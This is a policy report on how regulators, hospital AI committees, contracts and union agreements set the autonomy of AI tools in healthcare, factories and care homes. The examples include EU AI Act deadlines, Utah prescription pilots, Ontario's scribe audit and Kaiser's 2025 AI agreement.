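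The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. So the law permits less autonomy than the FDA allows in practice, and the agency could enforce the legal limit without new legislation.

Another federal agency, ARPA-H, which funds ambitious health research, is trying to raise the limit on AI autonomy through the FDA's normal process. Its ADVOCATE programme aims to develop an AI agent that cares for people with heart disease around the clock, and a second agent to supervise it. If the FDA authorises the agent, its permission to operate would be based on an intended use the FDA has reviewed instead of a waiver, and hospitals outside Utah could rely on that permission too.

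### Europe's human-oversight rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but its main duties for "high-risk" systems did not yet apply in December 2026. Lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cooley sets out the new dates in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. From 2 December 2027, the duties will cover the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including monitoring workers and ranking emergency patients. From 2 August 2028, they will cover AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

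Article 14 sets minimum requirements for human control. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system. The amount of oversight must match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Article 14 requires human confirmation before anyone acts on an output in only one case. When a system identifies people at a distance by features such as their faces, two people must normally check the match first. For all other uses, an observer who can step in may be enough. A hospital that wants a doctor to approve each order will have to impose that rule itself.

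Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and suspend use if they find a serious risk. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this gives workers only a right to be informed. The Omnibus also weakened a related training duty, so organisations no longer have to "ensure" that staff understand AI, only to take measures that support their learning.

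Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must describe who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if it fails, and then notify the authorities of the results. Patients get no vote on the result. The duty applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and only for the uses listed in Annex III. A public hospital will therefore have to assess software that ranks emergency patients, but not an AI medical device that reads scans, even though a wrong reading could kill someone.

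Older systems may be exempt from these rules for years. According to Cooley, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards, as long as the design does not change significantly. The firm gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Hospitals can use their contracts to ask for the protections sooner, but they would have to negotiate for what the law will later require.

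### What the rules fix for factory robots

Factory robots were due to come under the same high-risk rules. The Omnibus instead moved machinery to a separate track, under which the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved, not dropped. That is true of the requirements on manufacturers, including human oversight, but the provisions to be carried over do not include Article 26. A worker beside a high-risk robot is therefore no longer entitled to advance notice under the AI Act, unless the robot also falls under Annex III. An older EU directive on workplace safety still requires employers to consult workers about the safety effects of new technology, and national laws can go further, as German law does through works councils.

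The law on the machines themselves will also change on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. If a machine's behaviour can evolve and it works with varying autonomy, its control system must not let it act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Self-driving mobile machines must, where relevant, let a supervisor receive information and stop them remotely. These rules limit autonomy, but the manufacturer defines the task and the space.

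The regulation also makes it risky for a factory to raise a robot's autonomy level without the manufacturer. Suppose the factory's engineers install software that lets a robot leave its marked area. If the manufacturer did not plan for this, and the change creates a hazard that requires new protective measures, the factory takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. An update the manufacturer planned from the start would not have this effect. Hexagon could therefore give its robot at BMW more autonomy, as it aims to do, with much less legal difficulty than if BMW made the same change alone.

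Most of the practical detail comes from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for integrators, the firms or in-house teams that install a robot for a particular job. The integrator has to assess the whole installation, because a robot arm that is harmless with a foam pad can be lethal with a blade. This means listing every task, including cleaning, repairs and predictable misuse, and estimating how badly and how often each could hurt someone. The integrator then removes hazards by design where possible, adds guards or sensors for the rest, and warns people about any remaining risk.

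One method in the standard keeps a robot far enough from people that it can always stop before reaching them. The minimum gap is the distance a person walks while the robot reacts and brakes, plus the distance the robot travels in that time, plus allowances for sensor error and outstretched arms. For example, a hypothetical robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.4 seconds to brake. Before it stops, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres and the robot covers 0.3, so the gap must be at least 1.1 metres before allowances. If the robot moves twice as fast with the same brakes, the gap grows to about 2.4 metres. A manager who wants a faster line has to find the extra floor space or choose another safeguard.

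Cutting the power makes most robot arms safe, but a humanoid has to balance and may fall on somebody. A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover robots that stay upright only through active control, whether on legs or wheels. It was still in development in July 2026, with publication expected in 2026 or 2027 at the earliest, according to Humanoid.guide's *Hyundai Workers Strike Over Atlas Humanoid Deployment*, which relies on a report by TechTimes. The same article notes that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, had no regulations for humanoids working among people. American employers still have a general duty to protect staff from recognised hazards, but those using humanoids in factories must work out for themselves much of what that duty requires.

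### What care inspectors look for

Care inspectorates regulate care homes and the care they provide, but do not license the devices they use. In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) enforces regulations that require safe care, consent, dignity, privacy and enough suitable staff. A home that installs bedside monitors must assess the risks to residents and make sure the equipment is safe. If a resident lacks the mental capacity to agree, staff must follow the law on best-interests decisions.

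None of these regulations sets an autonomy level for a monitor or a number of night rounds. The Dorset homes that cut their scheduled checks did not need the CQC to approve the new number. If a resident came to harm because nobody checked on them, the CQC could investigate and, in serious cases, prosecute. That risk gives managers a reason to be careful, but enforcement comes mainly after the harm, and an inspector who visits during the day will learn little about what the monitor missed at night.

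American nursing homes that take public insurance money must meet federal conditions from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), including adequate supervision to prevent accidents, sufficient nursing staff, and respect for residents' privacy. Under the agency's guidance for inspectors, an alarm that sounds when a resident moves in a bed or chair may count as a physical restraint if the resident stops moving for fear of setting it off. This is a perceptive rule because it depends on how the technology affects the resident. However, a silent monitor might easily pass that test even if the resident is left alone for too long.

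### How well regulators are placed to decide

There is good reason to trust a regulator to set the maximum level of autonomy, because it doesn't benefit from the staff time saved by removing human checks, such as the 667 hours saved by dropping a pharmacist's check. It can also demand evidence that a single institution could never obtain. The FDA could make approval of an eye test depend on a trial at ten sites, whereas a care home with twelve beds can only accept or reject the supplier's figures.

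Regulators may not be fully independent, though. Utah announced its pilot with Doctronic in a news release titled *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, although the agreement disclaims any endorsement and state officials later wrote that the state does not promote any private company. An office that exists to run experiments has some interest in seeing them go ahead. The licensing board, which had no such interest, learned of the pilot late.

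Regulators can also move too slowly or too quickly. EU lawmakers adopted human-oversight rules in 2024 that will not apply to medical devices until 2028, and hospitals will have bought several generations of software by then. Utah went from announcing prescription renewals to approving first prescriptions in nine months, but before it had published robust evidence of benefit. Utah's agreements expire, and the office can withdraw permission at any time, so a mistake there should be easier to undo than one in a statute.

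The more serious weakness is that these rules depend on the maker's description of its product. The FDA starts from a product's intended use, and the Machinery Regulation from the task its manufacturer defines. Under the Omnibus, whether an AI component has a "safety function" depends on the purpose its provider states. Components meant only for automation, convenience or efficiency do not qualify, though Cooley adds that they can still be high-risk if their failure would endanger people. A company therefore has an incentive to describe its product modestly. A busy ward may come to rely on the product for much more than the description covers, and only people on the ward are likely to notice.

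Some institutions have almost no AI-specific rules to follow. In *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals*, Watts, Newell and Ip (2026) found no detailed AI-specific laws in force for hospitals in the Canadian province, and no mention of AI in the accreditation standards that hospital boards rely on. The three lawyers conclude that a board with AI in its hospital is already overseeing it, "deliberately or by default", because the board's general legal duty to monitor the hospital also covers the software. The table shows how much regulators leave to such boards, and to their counterparts in factories and care homes, as of December 2026.

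| Setting | What regulators fix | What the institution decides | What no specific rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital, authorised device | The use for which the maker may sell it, including any clinician review | Whether to add checks | Whether the reviewer has enough time |
| US hospital, exempt decision software | The four conditions for exemption | Who reviews recommendations, and how closely | How often doctors may accept them unread |
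| Utah prescription renewals | Medicines allowed, phases of review, reporting | Whether a pharmacy sends a renewal back to a doctor | The agreement rate needed to enter the next phase |
| EU hospital, high-risk AI (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Ability to oversee and interrupt; competent overseers; notice to workers | Whether a person approves each action | A veto for patients |
| EU factory robot | Defined task and space; ability to stop and correct it | Layout, speed and staffing, within the integrator's assessment | Safe balance and falling in humanoids, until ISO 25785-1 appears |
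| Care home in England or the US | Safe care, privacy, sufficient staff | What triggers an alert; how many night rounds remain | How many missed events are acceptable |

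## How hospital committees buy and approve AI

In hospitals, committees handle most of the questions that regulators leave open. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, found that 66% of American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, such as software that estimates whether a patient will get worse, held a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. Since 74% of the hospitals using predictive AI named more than one accountable body, a product can pass several reviews without anyone explicitly deciding how much it may do by itself.

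Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 73% of American hospitals used AI scribes, software that writes up consultations, in 2025. No other kind of AI in the survey was as widely used. To follow a scribe from request to use, suppose that a hospital's clinics ask for one that can also draft orders for tests and medicines. The example is hypothetical, but hospitals and their lawyers have described each step the request would go through.

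### The request and the risk rating

In the model that Watts and colleagues propose for Ontario, before any work begins, a request for an AI tool starts with a form that lists the problem, an owner, the intended users, the data and a measure of success. UChicago Medicine puts all AI products through one intake process and sorts them by risk before evaluating them (Dyrda, 2026, *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*). Clinics influence the autonomy level at this stage because they describe the task. If they enter only "write the note", the committee may never discuss what the tool does with orders.

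The risk rating then determines how closely the hospital looks at the product. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, which health-system leaders helped to design, has a checklist to screen for low-risk tools and an in-depth review for the rest. Watts and colleagues also let the rating determine who approves:

| Tier | Example | Who approves |
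|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scheduling and billing | Chief information or technology officer |
| 2 | Software that flags patients who are getting worse | Chief executive, with the endorsement of the AI committee, the senior medical officer and the finance chief |
| 3 | Software that produces a diagnosis by itself | Chief executive, with the senior medical officer's endorsement and a privacy or legal review |
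| 4 | An agent that carries out clinical work in many steps without approval of each one | The hospital's board, in advance |

If the senior medical officer declines to endorse a tier 3 product, the chief executive can still approve it, but only if the board's quality committee backs it.

This is a law firm's proposal, and it is not yet clear how well it works in a hospital. Its main strength is that products with more autonomy need approval from higher up. The difficulty is that the hospital has to know a product's autonomy level before rating it. A scribe that drafts orders for a doctor would probably be in tier 2, but it would be in tier 4 if it placed routine orders by itself. If a setting controls whether it does so, the hospital could approve the scribe in tier 2 and change the setting later. Watts and colleagues say that a material change in autonomy "may" require a new rating and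 approval, but the policy should require both for a change this large.

### The evidence

Next, the committee examines the vendor's evidence. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare quality, advises hospitals to ask for clinical validation data, known ways the product fails, and results for particular groups of patients. But in a 2025 survey of hospital leaders, 80% said that vendors' claims about AI were difficult to verify without formal governance (Advisory Board, 2025).

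Ontario's experience with AI scribes shows the risk of relying on vendors' claims. The province's purchasing agency approved 20 scribe vendors based largely on what they said about themselves. Ontario's Auditor General then found that all 20 systems had produced inaccurate or incomplete notes, according to Watts and colleagues. Nine had made up clinical information, 12 had recorded the wrong medicines, and 17 had missed important details about patients' mental health.

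The agency had given accuracy only 4% of the weight in its scoring, so a vendor with no points for accuracy could have scored 96 out of 100. Watts and colleagues recommend minimum passing scores, which would prevent this, and a live demonstration on realistic cases. They also point out that a hospital buying from the approved list remains responsible for its own checks. Those checks matter more if the scribe drafts orders, because a wrong medicine in the note could then become a wrong prescription ready to sign.

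### CommonSpirit's committee

CommonSpirit Health, a Catholic non-profit system with about 150 hospitals, was renegotiating its contract for an AI scribe when the vendor could not meet the system's requirements on the use of patient data. CommonSpirit's 25-member data and AI governance committee ended the negotiation. Daniel Barchi, the chief information officer, summarised the decision as "You're out" in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*.

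*What's Holding AI Back?* (Wicklund, 2025) describes a three-stage review. Projects first go through data management and patient advisory councils, then a committee, and finally an executive steering committee for IT. The middle committee meets every two weeks and makes most, if not all, of the refusals. Its members include ethicists, nurses, lawyers, and specialists in finance, cybersecurity and medical data. It has turned projects down over concerns about clinical effectiveness, how an outside company might use data, and bias.

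CommonSpirit's committee rarely refuses a proposal. In October 2025 CommonSpirit had about 200 AI tools in use and had rejected 15 proposals. By July 2026 it had 260 tools and 17 rejections, an increase of roughly 60 tools and two rejections in about nine months. The committee met about 20 times in that period, so it had to deal with around three new tools at each meeting, on top of any changes to old ones. Staff may drop poor ideas early or improve them to meet the committee's conditions, so a low number of refusals doesn't prove that the committee is weak. Anyone judging the committee should probably ask what it changed in the products it approved.

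The scribe decision is good evidence that the committee has real power. It was ready to lose a vendor over its terms, at some inconvenience to the doctors waiting for the software. However, it is easy for a hospital to be firm about data protection, because a leak would hurt the hospital as well as its patients. It is harder to be firm about autonomy, because more of it can save the hospital money while increasing the risk to patients. In explaining refusals, Barchi has not said that a tool would do too much by itself.

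CommonSpirit deals with that question mainly through a general rule that a clinician always stands between the AI and the patient, and CommonSpirit will not pursue autonomous diagnosis. Marijka Grey, one of its physician executives, explained in Catholic Health World's *CommonSpirit reviews clinical, ethical aspects in data and AI decision-making* (2025) that the inherent risk grows as AI becomes more autonomous. The rule may stop staff from proposing very autonomous tools, but it still allows anything from a doctor reading every drafted order to one signing a whole list at a glance.

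Other hospital systems divide the work differently. Hackensack Meridian Health, in New Jersey, has a steering committee, a clinical advisory group and a working group on automation, which together manage every AI product it buys or builds. It lists finance, legal, human resources and network growth among the departments leading the programme, but not nursing or ethics. Clinicians can give their views through the advisory group, though the word "advisory" suggests that they have no veto. Intermountain Health has no separate AI committee. It wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of each existing board committee, and teams within each field aim to decide on an idea within 30 days. This puts decisions closer to people who know the work, but it also means that the same people may propose and approve a tool.

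### What the contract can fix

A contract can limit autonomy in ways the hospital's own policy cannot, because it also binds the vendor. The table lists the main terms for the scribe.

| Term | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted actions | An update cannot add new kinds of order, or remove the doctor's approval, unless the hospital agrees | The hospital has to renegotiate to get useful new functions |
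| Advance notice of model changes | The hospital can repeat its tests before patients are exposed | Waiting can delay a safety fix, and the vendor may decide which changes are worth announcing |
| Logs of drafts, edits and approvals | The hospital can see how often doctors correct the software, and can investigate errors | Somebody has to read them, and managers could use them to monitor individual doctors |
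| A right to switch the software off | The hospital can stop it immediately without the vendor's consent | The right is worth little if staff can no longer work without the software |
| Limits on the vendor's use of patient data | Patients' conversations do not train products for other customers | The vendor has less material for fixing errors that affect this hospital's patients |

The list of permitted actions is the most valuable of these terms because it sets the autonomy level. The others mostly help a hospital notice or undo a change. Watts and colleagues recommend a tested way for a person to override any system that can influence a clinical decision, and enough notice of model changes to assess their effects. The objection about safety fixes is serious, but a contract can meet it by letting the vendor install an urgent fix at once, as long as the vendor tells the hospital and the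 fix does not widen what the software may do.

A data term that forbids all learning from a hospital's records protects privacy but gives up some improvement in the product. Saad Bashir, whose company Amigo AI sells clinical agents, told the hospital association's meeting that buyers should ask whether an agent improves based on their own patients or on a general shared model. A hospital could let the vendor use corrections only for that hospital's version of the product, if the vendor is willing to maintain one.

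Hospitals have difficulty obtaining logs and documents after they sign a contract. In *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, Black Book Research reported that only 22% of 182 hospital leaders were highly confident they could produce a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days. HIT Consultant reports that 41% in the same survey named missing vendor documents, such as reports on how a model's performance had drifted, as a barrier. *The VIBE-HI framework* notes that in December 2025 federal officials proposed to stop requiring "model cards", which describe how an AI model works and where it fails, for certified decision software in records systems. If that happens, hospitals will depend more on their contracts to get this information.

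CommonSpirit could insist on its terms because vendors don't want to lose a customer with 150 hospitals. A single rural hospital may have to accept the standard contract or go without the product. Hospitals that buy together could get better terms, but Ontario's approved list shows that joint buying can also leave every member relying on the same weak evaluation.

### The local test and the settings

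The hospital should test the scribe with its own accents, specialties and records before using it with patients. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) surveyed just over two dozen health-system leaders and reported that 92% evaluated outside AI products before use. Their methods ranged from formal protocols to limited pilots, and only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. UPMC has an interest in showing that others lack one, because it built its own test platform with de-identified patient data.

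Hospitals can first run the software in "shadow mode", where its output has no effect. UCHealth, in Colorado, starts its administrative agents this way and lets them "earn" autonomy once they prove accurate, according to a trade article reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). UCHealth gives the agents no access to ordering and keeps an immediate kill switch. Shadow mode is a safe way to find errors such as one at Intermountain, where a tool read a nurse's note about housekeeping preparing a room and reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". But because shadow mode tests only the software, it cannot show whether doctors will still read the drafts after six months of mostly correct ones.

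Checking everything also gets expensive. WellSpan Health, a nine-hospital system, has an agent that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, and a person reviews the interactions before the agent is given greater autonomy. If each review took two minutes, checking every call would take nearly 4,700 hours a month, or about 29 full-time employees. At some point WellSpan will have to choose between paying for that and checking a sample, and that choice will be a decision about autonomy even if nobody changes the software.

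Whoever configures the clinics' scribe makes much of the decision about its autonomy. Suppose the committee has approved the product on condition that "a physician reviews every order". In one configuration, each drafted order starts unselected, and the doctor has to select it. In another, all the drafts start selected, and a single click signs them. Both satisfy the condition on paper. With five drafts, the first requires the doctor to make five choices, while the second requires a choice only if the doctor objects to an order. An IT analyst may pick the configuration, or the hospital may keep the vendor's default.

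The committee should therefore approve the settings as well as the product. Its written approval could state which types of order the scribe may draft, whether any are selected by default, and who may change these settings. This would take more of the committee's time, and clinicians might reasonably complain if every small adjustment took two weeks. A sensible compromise would let the IT team make any change that doesn't alter the number or kind of human approvals, and send other changes back to the committee.

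After approval, someone needs to be responsible for the permission. Watts and colleagues identify four common failures once a product is in use: the vendor changes the model without saying so, the work around the product changes, nobody is assigned to monitor it, or staff start using it for something else. The clinics' scribe could fail in the last way without any technical change. If the emergency department starts using it, doctors with much less time will be approving its orders.

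### Features that arrive in an update

All of these steps depend on somebody asking to buy something, which is increasingly unnecessary because hospitals can get AI from the company that already supplies their electronic records. Richwine and colleagues found that 81% of American hospitals used AI in 2025, and that 75% of those used at least some AI tools from their records supplier. Of the hospitals that used AI to write discharge summaries, 67% got that tool only from their records supplier.

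A hospital that bought its records system years ago may get a new AI feature without a new purchase, competing offers or a separate contract. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) describes three ways this happens. Athenahealth adds AI features through routine updates at no extra cost. Meditech includes them in its subscription. Epic ships several under its standard contract, but hospitals still activate them through their own build and governance process. A hospital can therefore treat activating Epic's features as an approval decision, even though it makes no new purchase.

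New features can also raise the autonomy of a product that a hospital has already approved. Oracle has added automated order creation to its clinical AI agent, which also writes notes. A hospital that approved the agent to write notes could end up with the order-drafting product that the invented clinics had to request.

Epic's Agent Factory now lets hospitals make such changes themselves. They can build AI agents without writing code, add their own policies and deploy the agents on their own schedule, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026). Epic plans to make it generally available in 2027, but some hospitals are already using it. Advocate Health uses "autonomous agents" in its inpatient pharmacy and to prepare charts for infusions, according to Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026). Readers cannot tell from the word "autonomous" which actions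 a pharmacist must approve.

An Epic executive told MedCity News (2026) that new tools sometimes go from concept to deployment in days or weeks. A committee that meets every two weeks, as CommonSpirit's does, could miss the whole process. Barchi expects much of the AI that hospitals use to come built into products they already own, and compares separate AI products to aftermarket parts for a car. If he is right, committees that only review purchases will review a shrinking share of the AI their hospitals use.

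Cedars-Sinai, in Los Angeles, requires central review of existing AI tools as well as new ones, has added AI checks to its ordinary IT intake, and is building a registry of everything in use, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling the rise of ‘shadow AI’*. A hospital could go further by keeping new features off until somebody approves them, and by requiring a fresh review whenever an update lets the software take an action that a person used to take. These rules would also delay harmless features, so it makes sense to exempt those that only display information or tidy up text.

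### What the surveys say about committees

The widely quoted figure that 84% of American health systems have an AI governance committee comes from a survey of only 51 organisations. The foundation of CHIME, an association of health IT executives, ran the survey, and Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025) announced the results. Even if the 51 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 92%, and organisations interested in AI governance may have been more likely to answer. Censinet sells software for managing AI risks, so it benefits from alarming results.

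Only 59% of the organisations had a formal process requiring approval before AI goes into use. Five, or about 10%, used automated monitoring to detect AI in their products. (The question was about detection, although people sometimes describe this as an automated inventory.) About half relied on informal discovery, and the same share on vendors' release notes. 63% planned to introduce AI agents within a year.

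ONC's much larger survey, of 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, looks more reassuring. It found that 82% evaluated models for accuracy and 79% monitored or evaluated them after introduction, though only 71% checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% checked all or most for bias. These results are compatible with Censinet's, because a hospital can test every model that staff submit and still not know about the ones that arrived in an update. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports.

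A third survey, of finance chiefs at 233 health systems in 2025, found that 70% of the systems had some process for governing AI but only 18% had a mature programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems*. The mature programmes were mostly at large systems, and only half of them said they had enough resources.

### Are committees the natural deciders?

There are strong practical reasons to let the committee set the autonomy level. It controls whether the hospital buys the product, and it can demand evidence that no individual doctor or patient could obtain. Its members collectively understand the software, the law and the ward, and it can act much faster than a legislature.

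The main argument against letting hospital committees set autonomy levels is that they work for the buyer. CommonSpirit estimates that AI and other automation save it more than $100 million a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI at CommonSpirit*. A committee there has to weigh risks to patients against savings that its employer is already counting on. Even honest members can give the savings too much weight, because they see them in the budget every month, while a missed error may never be discovered.

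Beside its figures on AI, CommonSpirit's dashboard displays the number 120, for the people who died in North American hospital car parks and garages in the previous year. The aim is to remind leaders that healthcare is full of risks and that refusing AI can also cause harm. Refusing AI can indeed cause harm, and a committee should count the patients who go without a useful tool. But deaths in car parks don't help it judge whether an AI scribe should place orders. For that, it should compare the scribe's errors with those doctors make when they write orders themselves, and with those they miss when they approve the scribe's orders.

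Broader membership could correct some of this bias, but committees often leave out the people with the least to gain from the savings. Only a quarter of the committees in the CHIME survey included anyone responsible for ethics, while 63% included the chief information officer. Some hospitals involve unions or patients, and CommonSpirit consults patient advisory councils first, but the right to be consulted does not let them block a product.

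Many hospitals also lack the staff to govern AI. In the Black Book survey, hospitals with one or two sites devoted a median of 2.3% of their IT, quality and safety budget to this work, compared with 6.8% at the largest systems. If a hospital's budget for those areas were $4 million, 2.3% would be $92,000, which might pay for one employee. That person would have to rate risks, check vendors' evidence, negotiate contracts and read logs, probably alongside another job.

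Small hospitals also use AI. After adjusting for other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were less likely than others to use predictive AI but just as likely to use generative AI, which powers AI scribes. Hospitals are starting to get outside help. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI (HIT Consultant, 2026). Certification can show that a hospital has a process, but someone still has to carry it out for each product.

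A small hospital that lacks the staff to test a more autonomous setting does best to keep the scribe at a low level, where the orders it drafts are unselected by default and a doctor approves each one. Approving each order takes up doctors' time, and a small hospital has few doctors. A shared committee could spread the cost of testing across several hospitals, but each hospital would still need someone with the authority to switch the software off and enough staff on duty to manage without it.

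## How hospital workers bargain over AI

A collective agreement, the contract between an employer and a union, is harder to change than a hospital committee's AI policy because the union has to consent. American nurses' unions have begun to use these agreements to limit what AI may do in hospitals, or at least to get advance notice of new tools. The fullest account of such bargaining comes from Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit insurer and hospital group with more than 240,000 employees.

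### What nurses say is at stake

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the research group AI Now Institute, follows a fictional nurse called Susan, whose night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She had asked not to work that night, but after a week of trying she had found nobody on staff who could override the AI scheduling system. During the shift she checks AI-written notes and orders for mistakes, and by morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. Wells and Park argue that technical benchmarks are too narrow a test, because AI also changes what nurses do and who has power over them.

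Susan's schedule illustrates how an autonomy level can look cautious in a written policy and still fail. A hospital may state that people can overrule its software, but the software's output stands if nobody on duty has the authority to overrule it. Susan is a composite character, so her schedule cannot show how common such nights are.

A nurse who has the authority to overrule software may still be penalised for using it. Nurses who advise Kaiser's patients by telephone told The Markup that managers criticise them for calls longer than 15 minutes (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care*, 2026). Pa Vue, who attends performance meetings as a union representative, said she had seen nurses get lower scores for following their professional opinion instead of the software's recommendation. Kaiser replied that it does not use average call length to assess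 performance and that people oversee the tools in its call centres.

The two accounts conflict. A public-records request in 2024 turned up no patient complaints about call times, but this is weak evidence of safety, since patients may not know why a nurse ended a call and nurses seldom learn what happened to the patient. If Vue is right, a contract that lets nurses override AI must also stop managers from marking them down for doing so.

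National Nurses United, a union of more than 225,000 nurses, surveyed nurses about AI tools in 2024. Healthcare Brew (2024) reported that 40% of respondents could not override algorithms' predictions about patients' outcomes. Two thirds said their own assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's, which is when the power to override matters. The union campaigns on this subject, so its respondents may not be typical.

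A Kaiser spokesperson told KFF Health News, in general terms, that AI tools "don't make medical decisions" and that physicians and care teams remain at the centre. This may well be true of diagnoses and prescriptions, but it does not answer the complaint about scores, which can influence a nurse's medical decisions without making them.

### The negotiations at Kaiser

About a quarter of Kaiser's employees, some 62,000 people, belong to unions in the Alliance of Health Care Unions. The formal partnership between Kaiser and its unions began in 1997 after a period of strikes. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides negotiated over AI in 2025.

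Thomas Kochan, an MIT professor, had advised both sides before observing them. In late 2024 he presented a framework for involving workers in AI decisions, first to the Alliance's leaders and then to a joint committee of managers and unions. He also suggested the kind of negotiating group they later formed. In April 2025, shortly before the talks began, the researchers agreed to observe without advising and to let both sides suggest changes to a draft of the study. They sat in on the unions' private meetings but not on management's. The study includes much that is awkward for both sides, so their review doesn't seem to have made it bland. Its praise for the outcome deserves more caution, because the outcome partly follows Kochan's own advice.

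The group had 34 negotiators, half from the unions and half from management. It met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time, and spent more than 150 hours on the subject. Two facilitators led it through "interest-based bargaining", in which each side explains why it wants something instead of defending a fixed demand. Their stock example was two people who want the same orange. Asking what each needs it for may reveal a way to satisfy both.

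This method worked less well for deciding when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a role from "inception", when Kaiser decides which problem to solve and whether AI is a sensible way to solve it. Managers agreed that early involvement could help, but some said the earliest realistic stage was the start of implementation planning. They cited confidential dealings with suppliers, the technical knowledge needed, and the number of places in Kaiser where technology projects begin. One manager warned that promising involvement from inception would lead to grievances, because nobody could say exactly when a project began.

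The manager's warning was reasonable, but with the later start workers would lose most of their influence over autonomy. In the earlier example of the AI scribe, the clinics specify in their request whether it should only write notes or also draft orders. By the time the hospital plans the rollout, it has chosen the product and probably the tasks, though staff can still improve the training and the timetable. Dated milestones, such as the day a request reaches the technology committee, would have been easier to enforce than "inception" and still early enough.

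The unions also proposed joining Kaiser's existing technology committees. Managers objected that the committees handle financial and confidential matters and need specialised knowledge, and both sides accepted that committee seats alone would not solve the problem of timing. When the unions repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI already in use, managers answered that compiling one might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues attribute this partly to Kaiser's decentralised purchasing and partly to the fact that too few IT specialists were present. The managers' answer weakens Kaiser's assurances of human oversight, because unlisted tools are difficult to oversee.

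A third dispute was over the word "override". Managers said the law already requires licensed clinicians to make the decisions and holds them accountable. But the Alliance also represents many workers without a licence, and its negotiators wanted to protect those workers' judgement too. A clerk might know, for instance, that a patient depends on a lift from a neighbour and will miss the morning appointment that the software recommends. The final text avoids the word "override".

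### What the wording gives workers

*AI and Technology* (2025), by Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, creates a task force of five union and five management members. It also gives a role to teams of staff in individual departments. The table compares its main phrases with stronger wording a union could ask for.

| Subject | Operative words | What workers get | Stronger wording |
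|---|---|---|---|
| Overruling AI | "the ability to intervene, as appropriate" | A principle; the text does not say who judges what is appropriate | Any worker may depart from a recommendation within her job, without a lower score |
| Early involvement | Input into a process that "may include" identifying the problem | Consultation, at a stage still to be settled | Notice before Kaiser chooses a product, with a fixed period for comment |
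| Projects in two or more regional markets | "share and discuss"; "make recommendations" | Information and consultation | A written answer to each recommendation, and an arbiter for a short list of disputes |
| AI that monitors performance | Kaiser "will inform the union, per local practice" | Information | Notice by a set date, and the union's consent before managers use the results in discipline |

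Unions and management have equal numbers on the ten-member body, but this matters much less because the body only makes recommendations. Kaiser can go ahead with a project even if all ten members oppose it, and the agreement does not require Kaiser to give reasons. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the statement of values at the start of the agreement does not set clear, enforceable limits.

Suppose Kaiser decided to let an AI scribe place routine test orders without a doctor's approval. (It has announced no such plan.) If the change covered two markets, the task force could discuss it, call in experts and recommend against it. If it covered only one, it would fall outside the task force's normal scope, although members could agree to look at any large project. The unions would then have to rely on local bargaining, which the agreement says the task force does not replace.

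The sentence on monitoring may be the easiest to enforce, because it gives Kaiser a definite duty and sends disputes through the procedures in local contracts. But a union could win only the notice it should have received, and managers could still introduce the tool.

UFCW Local 400 (2026), one of the unions, told its members that it had secured a joint commitment to ensure that AI would "support—not replace—workers". The agreement contains no such promise, so some workers may think they have won more than they have. On jobs, it refers to earlier agreements, including one that protects staff against layoffs when technology changes. That protection is valuable, but a worker who keeps a job at Kaiser can still lose the work she was trained for. Another union's summary, UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements* (2026), describes the result more accurately as an understanding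 that frontline workers have a voice.

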